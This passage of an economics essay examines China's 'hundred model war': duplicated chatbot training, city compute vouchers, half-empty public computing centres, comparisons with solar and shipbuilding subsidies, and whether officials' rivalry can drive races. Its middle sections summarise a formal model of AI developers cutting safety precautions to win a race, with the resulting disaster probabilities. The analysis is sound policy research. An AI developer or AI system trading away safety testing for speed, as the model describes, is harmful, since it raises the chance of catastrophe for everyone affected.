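| Best for society | 16 | 81.5% | 81.5 | 32 | 49.5 |
| Free entry | 49 | 99.4% | 99.4 | 98 | 1.4 |
| Free entry with a 30% subsidy | 71 | 99.9% | 99.9 | 142 | −42.1 |

Even without subsidies, free entry uses up almost the whole gain. The 33 companies that enter after the 16th cost a total of 66 and add a benefit of 18. They enter because most of what they hope to win would otherwise go to other companies. The subsidy then attracts another 22 companies, which cost a total of 44 and add a benefit of 0.5.

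The example assumes that the winner receives the full value of success. If other people benefit too, more attempts are justified. But if the companies still competed for a prize of 100, the 49th attempt would be worth its cost only if success were worth more than 3,100 to society.

### Copying and lasting benefits

It is generous to assume that developers' attempts in the hundred model war were independent. Colville writes that developers often trained their models on OpenAI's technology, and that even the web pages of the main Chinese chatbots looked like ChatGPT's. Rivals can easily end up with the same approach. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that the possible ways of attacking a scientific problem are often public knowledge, though less so in industry.

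If every company in the example uses the same design, they all succeed or all fail. The first attempt still adds 10, but the others add nothing. Five companies still enter because each can expect a fifth of that 10, and seven enter with the subsidy. Much more is wasted if the design has already been shown to work. The prize of 100 is then certain, and 50 companies spend a total of 100 competing for it when one company would have been enough.

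Real model builders fell between these extremes. They used similar basic designs but different data, engineering and chips, and some of those differences turned out to matter.

Lasting benefits are a reason to allow more attempts. If each attempt, successful or not, also trains engineers whose skills are worth 1 to the rest of the economy, the best number of attempts rises from 16 to 22. If the skills were worth 2, they would cover the whole cost of each attempt, and every attempt would be worthwhile.

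Skilled people were scarce. *Reshaping the policy system of AI big model industry* (Qian, Yang and Shi, 2025) cites a 2022 report that found fewer than four candidates for every ten jobs in machine learning and language processing. Alibaba's offers to 01.AI's team show that a company's engineers could be valuable even after it gave up on large models. But the skills engineers gained count as a benefit of the duplication only if they would not have gained them elsewhere. An engineer at a failing start-up might have learned as much at Alibaba or DeepSeek, and spreading scarce people over dozens of teams may have held back the best teams.

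### Models, vouchers and computing centres

Most companies keep their training costs secret, so the total can only be estimated. Qian, Yang and Shi cite a brokerage's estimate of $1.4 million for one training run of GPT-3 and between $2 million and $12 million for larger models. At these prices, a single training run for each of the roughly 100 models that government statisticians considered substantial in 2024 would have cost a total of 1 billion to 8.6 billion yuan.

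The full cost was certainly higher, because companies also pay for staff, experiments and failed runs. Zhipu alone spent 2.7 billion yuan on research in 2023 and 2024. If ten companies had spent as much, the total would have been 27 billion. Not all of the spending was waste, since several of the companies later produced leading models. The most doubtful cases from 2023 are general chatbots released when users already had several similar ones. After R1 came out, anyone training another general model from scratch needed a good reason to do so.

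Li was right to single out computing power in 2023, when good chips were scarce and one company's redundant training run could delay a better one elsewhere. In 2025, a redundant run at an idle local computing centre wasted little more than electricity and the engineers' time.

Voucher budgets and caps are public, but there is no national total of what cities paid out. Unclaimed vouchers cost almost nothing, and the caps limited the damage from the rest. Beijing's 2024 voucher covered at most 2.3 percent of an 86 million yuan bill. In the numerical example, a subsidy of that size brings in only one extra company, the 50th. Most voucher money probably went to companies for things they would have done anyway, which may be a poor use of a city's budget but wastes few chips. Shanghai's 30 percent subsidy, which had no stated cap, could have had a much larger effect on new training projects.

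The computing centres are a more serious case. The state investments that Reuters found in procurement documents total about 39.5 billion yuan. In 2025, 63 percent of chip-hours went unused. If that share of capacity stands idle for two years and then fills up, the centres lose about a quarter of their total chip-hours if the chips last five years, or 63 percent if the chips are worthless after two. That puts the loss on the state investment at roughly 10 billion to 25 billion yuan.

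This estimate is rough. It may be too high, because some of the money paid for buildings and power supplies, which last longer than chips, and because even a well-run centre cannot sell every hour. But it also counts every hour sold as useful, including hours that cities sold below cost, and it leaves out private investment and any spending missing from the procurement documents. Even so, the computing centres probably account for far more wasted public money than the vouchers, while private investors paid for most of the duplicate models.

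None of these sums shows what would have happened without local support. To find out, researchers would have to compare cities that introduced vouchers or built centres with similar cities that did not, before and after the support began. They would also have to check whether the supported cities had taken companies from their neighbours.

### The comparison with solar panels

Economists have done this for solar panels, where Chinese companies came to lead the world and later built far too many factories. The industry began with private companies and support from local governments, according to IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*. The companies exported most of what they made until 2012, when central subsidies began to create a growing home market.

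In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) studied 358 Chinese cities between 2004 and 2020, 43 of which introduced solar subsidies. They compared each subsidised city with a weighted combination of unsubsidised cities that had followed a similar path. After a city introduced subsidies, its solar companies' patents rose by an average of 64 percent. The number of solar companies also increased, as did their revenue and exports.

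In slides from July 2026, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues report that solar patents and revenue also rose in cities next to those with subsidies, probably because companies learned from one another. The subsidized cities' gains therefore did not come mainly at the expense of other cities. Using a model of the whole economy, the researchers estimate that the local subsidies account for 40 to 50 percent of the growth in Chinese solar innovation and revenue, and of the fall in prices.

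The study estimates that each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, before counting any benefit to the climate. But this figure measures extra revenue, most of which companies spend on workers, machines and materials. Under the definition of waste used here, that spending is a cost if the same people and materials could have produced something else, so a stricter calculation could give a much lower figure. The data also end in 2020, before the worst of the overcapacity.

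In the study, a uniform national subsidy with the same budget would have done no better than the cities' own policies, which suggests that local decisions were not the main problem. The type of subsidy mattered much more, and a package weighted towards innovation would have returned $5.24 per dollar. In AI, Beijing's rewards for leading models are closer to this kind of support than its vouchers for renting chips, but officials who judge novelty badly can still end up rewarding imitation.

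Knowledge about AI models spreads quickly, as it does with solar panels, because a developer anywhere can download an open model and learn from it. The comparison fits computing centres less well, because a solar company can sell its panels abroad or store them for a few months, while computing time that nobody buys is lost.

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues warn that solar's success may not carry over to every industry, and that older industries such as shipbuilding offer fewer opportunities to learn. *Industrial Policy Implementation*, a study of Chinese shipbuilding from 1998 to 2014, found that subsidies greatly increased China's share of the world market but led to low returns, idle capacity and many small producers. The subsidies came to $90 billion between 2006 and 2013, compared with $250 billion in revenue, according to an earlier version of the research described in ChinaTalk's *Chinese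 Shipbuilding Industrial Policy*.

The shipbuilding study found that production and investment subsidies could be justified if the aim was a larger market share, but that subsidies for new entrants were wasteful. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Bin Zahur (2019), in *Industrial policy*, report that most of the support had gone to new entrants. Shanghai's offer to pay up to 100% of a young company's compute rent for a year is the AI subsidy most like a subsidy for new entrants. It is easier to justify for a company with a new idea than for one that wants to train another general chatbot.

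## Whether officials' rivalry can drive a race without shareholders

Private investors funded most of the duplicate models of 2023, while public money paid for many of the half-empty computing centres. Critics of the wider AI race tend to blame investors. If they are right, officials who own no shares and cannot keep profits should have little reason to race. Chinese mayors are a useful test because they made the decisions about vouchers and computing centres, while founders and venture capitalists decided on the models.

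### The profit explanation

The Financial Times article *AI companies are just companies* supports the profit explanation, arguing that AI companies will seek the highest returns for shareholders that the law allows. It argues that "profit will win every time" when it conflicts with the principles that OpenAI and the head of Anthropic have published for what their models may do.

*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes two ways a medical practice could use an AI assistant. The assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The technology is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which one happens. The essay also notes that leading American laboratories tell investors how expensive their best models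 are.

According to this argument, AI developers race because they need money for their next training run, and investors prefer the company most likely to dominate the market. A company that pauses to test its model, or decides that the market has enough chatbots, risks losing investors to a rival. Removing the need to satisfy investors should therefore remove most of the pressure to race.

### The rivalry explanation

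The other explanation, from Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, applies to any competitors, whoever owns them. Alexander describes competitions in which people can get ahead by giving up something they value. Once everyone has given it up, nobody is ahead any more and they are all worse off. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* is a reply to the essay.

In one of his examples, rats on a crowded island compete for food. Some stop making art to forage more, and those that keep making it gradually die out. In another, countries buy weapons because their neighbours do, although all would be safer and richer if none did. A factory owner who wants to pay better wages can't if a cheaper rival would take the customers. Capitalism is one of many such traps.

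Two of his examples resemble the competition between Chinese cities. Places that cut taxes to attract companies end up no more attractive than before, but with less revenue. Politicians keep subsidising business because anyone who stops may lose office to someone who continues. The usual solution is an enforceable agreement.

### A race model without owners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar idea mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

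A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. Each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, three things follow:

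1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the gain is ε*se*/μ.
3. If it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n* on average.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety. With μ = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

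| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely in all these cases. So does information, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take a risk. Public rankings of models could therefore make a race more dangerous, even though they help customers.

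The model's formulas would be the same whether the teams were companies, ministries or universities. Enmity may be higher among officials, because two mayors cannot both get the same promotion. But the model assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team and that only one team can win, whereas a mayor who opens an unnecessary computing centre has not lost just because another city opened one first.

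### What each explanation predicts for China

If profit drives the race, money should go where investors expect a return and stop when they no longer expect one, and public bodies without investors should rarely duplicate each other's work. If rivalry alone can drive the race, officials should race too, and they should pay more attention to their rivals than to their customers. They might also welcome a rule that made everybody stop.

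Both explanations predict a race among start-ups, which are rivals as well as businesses, so evidence from private companies can't show which explanation is right. The public cases are more informative because they show whether a race can happen without shareholders.

| Case | Who decided | Who gained | Who bore the loss | Private investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclaimed vouchers in a Yangtze delta city | City officials, to match their neighbours | Hardly anyone | Almost no loss | No |
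| Loss-making public computing centre | City government, through its own company | Firms that rented cheap compute | The public | No |
| Sinnet's new data-centre racks | Company managers | Possibly customers | Shareholders | Yes |
| General models from China Mobile and China Telecom | Managers, with central encouragement | Trained staff and, at China Telecom, Huawei | The state and outside shareholders | Yes, alongside the state |
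| 01.AI's very large models | Founder and investors | Alibaba, which took on the team | Mainly private investors | Yes |
| ByteDance's and Alibaba's price cuts | Company managers | Customers | Mainly rival start-ups | Yes |
| Zhipu before its listing | Founders, private investors and city funds | Founders and investors, on paper | Public and private investors, had it failed | Yes, alongside cities |

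The unclaimed vouchers are the clearest sign of rivalry among officials, since no investor stood to profit from an unspent budget. Some local officials also wanted national guidance on vouchers, as one would expect if they were competing reluctantly. This is good evidence that rivalry motivated officials, but it is weak evidence of a costly race because unclaimed vouchers cost very little.

The public computing centre cost much more. The city kept it running at a loss to attract companies, which distinguishes it from private centres. Empty racks alone would not be evidence that officials were responsible, because Sinnet and other private companies also built more than they could fill.

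Private firms behaved more as the profit explanation predicts. They entered when investors expected large returns, and several left when money ran short or a free model undercut them. Investors started much of the race, but they also ended parts of it sooner than a city government would have.

In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records of generative AI models that companies had filed with regulators by November 2025. Qian concluded that private companies drive development, while local governments compete to attract clusters of them by offering money. Leading developers were pursuing specialised models instead of all trying to build ever-larger versions of the same thing, which fits poorly with the idea of a race toward a single goal.

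Zhipu's founders and private investors built the company, and cities invested heavily only later. Pangyue Cheng (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, finds this typical of state investment in private AI companies. The state usually holds a minority stake and the board keeps its powers, so city money can keep a private company in the race without officials choosing its next model. The funds also invested on much the same terms as private investors, so their investment doesn't show that they were indifferent to profit.

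The two phone companies are harder to classify. In a footnote to his 2007 paper, Zhou writes that heads of state-owned companies compete for promotion much as mayors do, since people move between the two kinds of post, and he gives China Mobile and its rival China Unicom as an example. The same motive could help explain why China Mobile and China Telecom each built a general model, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Central policy and the chance to sell AI services explain the decision at least as well.

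### Contests under central planning

The best evidence that officials can race without shareholders comes from the Mao era, when China had no stock market and almost no private industry for much of the time. During the Great Leap Forward, local leaders competed by exaggerating their grain harvests. According to Zhou, they also competed in the Mao era to form cooperatives and communes and to produce steel. Mao repeatedly handed economic powers to the provinces, which made it easier for them to compete. Each large transfer of power led to a surge of investment, shortages and economic disorder.

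These contests were political campaigns, and a local leader who held back risked more than a missed promotion. A mayor who declines to build a computing centre today faces no comparable risk. The Mao era shows that a destructive race can happen without shareholders, but not that ordinary career rivalry is enough to cause one.

Zhou, by contrast, thinks competition among officials did more good after the reforms because markets then disciplined it. Where markets are weak, officials who compete hard may expand state-owned firms with bank loans.

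### Is state capitalism still capitalism?

A defender of the profit explanation could reply that Chinese cities are themselves capitalists. They own companies, invest through funds, compete for tax revenue and, until recently, earned much of their income from land. Zhou calls local governments "quasi-companies" because they set yearly economic targets, seek financing and hold staff accountable for results.

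This is a fair description of a city, but a mayor, unlike an owner, cannot collect a dividend, sell a stake in the city or lose a personal investment when a centre fails. If "capitalism" covers every organisation that wants to grow, the profit explanation applies to Chinese cities too, but it no longer predicts that removing private shareholders would stop the race.

The objection is strongest for the city funds. Pudong's stake in Zhipu could make a profit, and at the August 2026 share price it had made a very large one. The unclaimed vouchers, by contrast, could not bring anyone a financial return unless a company claimed them.

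### Orders from the centre

Officials may instead have been obeying orders, with no need to race. Jamestown Foundation (2025) describes Chinese AI policy as a "single, state-directed project of geoeconomic power" that combines advanced research with wide use. In this view, the important race is between political systems, and similar projects in different provinces are parts of one plan.

Central policy explains some of the similarity. The NDRC recommended compute vouchers, and the national AI Plus plan covered every province. Cheng finds that local governments use financial support more than commands to align AI companies with central aims, so a subsidy that looks like competition may be a way of carrying out central policy.

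Obedience to the central government explains the excess less well than rivalry between officials does. Local governments and companies started more AI computing centres than national plans called for, and some cities later found ways around central limits on construction. If officials had only been following orders, they would presumably have obeyed those limits too.

Orders and rivalry can also work together when the central government names a goal and officials compete to be seen meeting it. In Alexander's account, a single ruler above all the competitors can end a destructive contest because the ruler has nothing left to win. China's leaders stand above the mayors, but they rely on those mayors to carry out policy and are themselves competing with the United States.

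### Fear of missing out

Fear of missing out can drive a race even without the prospect of profit or promotion. Colville quotes an unnamed AI entrepreneur who told Initium Media in 2024 that, because AI came up at every industry summit, people would think "if I don't do it, it will look like I'm not very active". Colville concludes that many companies launched models just to appear to meet political demands. City officials gave much the same reason for their vouchers.

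Such fear can have two causes. A mayor may copy a neighbour because the neighbour seems to know something about future demand. This mayor should stop on learning that the neighbour's computing centre is empty. Another mayor may copy because being behind is bad in itself, and would keep building even after learning about the empty centre, as long as superiors or the public still admired it. Only the second mayor is racing in the model's sense, but both build the same kind of computing centre.

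Construction continued after the reports of empty centres in early 2025, which is consistent with rivalry, but demand for compute also rose sharply, so a mayor who cared only about customers might have kept building too. The officials with unclaimed vouchers are a better example of rivalry, since they already knew they had little local demand.

Nintil's reply to Alexander argues that the traps become much weaker if people are 95 percent selfish instead of 100 percent. In the earlier example of two mayors, a mayor whose rival had already built a centre gained only 1 by building another, on a scale where promotion was worth 10. A mayor who counted wasting 500 million yuan as a personal loss of more than 1 would therefore hold back. The same mayor would still build if the rival had not, because the first centre was useful, so the two cities would end up with one centre between them.

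Some officials probably care that much. But copying also persists because officials can convince themselves that a project isn't a waste, which is easy when future demand for AI is uncertain.

### Managed pluralism

Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, explains the system with an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show" (政府搭台, 企业唱戏). The state plans energy, data centres, chips and the training of engineers, then invites companies to compete. Yu calls the result "managed pluralism" and notes that provinces and cities also compete for talent and high-tech industries.

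A commentary published by interest.co.nz and The Asset similarly compares the Chinese state to a platform company such as Apple. Leading AI companies are private, but the government sets the direction, arranges experiments and sometimes curbs "excessive competition". According to the commentary, the profits of individual firms are not the main measure of success in this system. Low prices and fast learning can strengthen the country while the companies lose money, as happened with solar panels and electric cars.

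If this is right, some of the apparent failure to coordinate is deliberate. Alexander's traps are competitions that nobody wants, but the central government wanted Chinese companies to compete and gained strong open models from their competition.

Managed pluralism describes the competition among model companies better than the competition among cities. Leaders can want competition and still dislike many of its effects. No one planning a national system would ask a city with little demand to budget for vouchers that nobody would claim, or ask a state-owned centre to rent out chips below cost to attract a company from the next province.

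### Three meanings of "racing"

"Racing" can mean spending more, building more of the same thing, or releasing stronger systems with less care. These often happen together, but each can happen without the others. A city can double its voucher budget without duplicating anything if companies use the money for new kinds of models. Ten cities can build identical computing centres without releasing any AI system. A laboratory can skip its tests without spending more.

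State investment in AI computing centres rose about tenfold between 2023 and 2024, and cities raised the limits on their compute vouchers as they competed for the same companies. Some of this increase was a response to central policy and real demand, but the interviews with local officials show that other cities' offers also contributed.

There is also good evidence that both officials and companies duplicated work. Cities offered similar vouchers and built similar centres, while private firms built similar chatbots. Investors could stop a start-up's duplication by refusing it more money, but residents had no such power over a mayor.

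The evidence on officials' rivalry has almost no bearing on whether competition leads developers to release models carelessly. Armstrong and colleagues modelled that kind of racing, and it is the kind that matters most for AI safety. A mayor who pays for a second computing centre wastes money, but does not decide how thoroughly anyone tests a model.

### How measured goals crowd out care

There is still a good theoretical reason to worry. Zhou draws on a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. If pay depends on the measured tasks, workers will put their effort there and neglect the others, even when those are just as important.

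An official might have 100 working hours to divide between attracting investment and checking safety. Superiors can count investment, but they can't count the accidents that safety checks prevent. If promotion depends heavily on investment, the official will spend nearly all 100 hours attracting it. With a fixed salary and no competition for promotion, the official might work only 60 hours but divide them evenly. Employers therefore often prefer weak incentives for jobs with several important duties.

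Zhou asks why China chose strong incentives for its officials. He answers that residents and companies know most about how well an official works but have no direct say in the official's career. Superiors know much less, so without a measurable contest many officials might do nothing or take bribes. He regards a contest over growth as the lesser evil, since it at least produced growth.

Officials' competition for promotion helped weaken safety enforcement in coal mines. Some local governments believed that strict enforcement would slow growth and reduce tax revenue. Zhou writes that they interfered with inspectors, relaxed enforcement and protected mines that broke the rules. Bribery was another cause. In the 1990s the central government began moving safety inspection and several other kinds of regulation out of local control, but local leaders still had enough influence over the inspectors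 to put pressure on them.

Adding safety to the list of targets would help only partly. Officials would work on the parts of safety that their superiors measured, perhaps the number of inspections, and neglect the rest. Zhou would prefer to let public opinion affect officials' careers, through stronger local assemblies, elections with more candidates than posts, and more scrutiny by the press.

### Whether cities have made AI less safe

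The same thing could happen in AI only if local officials had some influence over how carefully companies test their models, testing slowed the companies down, and superiors noticed the delay more than the risk. The last condition is easy to believe, because superiors would have trouble seeing whether a company had tested its models well.

The first condition is much weaker for chatbots than for mining. A coal mine stays in one place, and local leaders had influence over its inspectors. A public chatbot needs a filing with the national internet regulator, and a mayor cannot simply waive that requirement.

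Subsidies give cities some influence, but the main subsidy condition related to a model's behavior is that the company complete the regulator's filing. A fixed reward for a new filing gives the company a reason to pass, but no reason to test more thoroughly than the regulator requires. This is a small example of the multitask problem, although the company might not have tested further without the reward either.

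The clearest case of an authority choosing speed over strictness involves the central government. After ChatGPT appeared, officials drafted a rule requiring all training data to comply with China's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reports that the rule would have set Chinese companies back by months, because early models learned from widely available material that included Reddit and Wikipedia. The rule never took effect in that form. It concerned political content more than dangerous abilities, and cities did not have the authority to make the decision.

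Central leaders' willingness to regulate AI has also changed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a "go-go era" of ambitious goals, heavy investment and minimal regulation, and links later changes to how confident leaders felt about China's technology. Light regulation therefore predates the hundred model war, and may depend more on competition with other countries than on competition among mayors.

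None of this shows that rivalry among officials made any developer test less. A proper study would compare companies with and without city funding on how long they took to release a finished model, which dangerous abilities they tested for, and whether they ever delayed a release because of the test results. It would also have to separate officials' influence from that of investors, which would be difficult for Zhipu because city funds and private investors both held buyback rights that gave it a reason to list quickly. Such rights could also push a company to release models sooner, but that pressure would come from the terms of the investment, whichever kind of investor held them.
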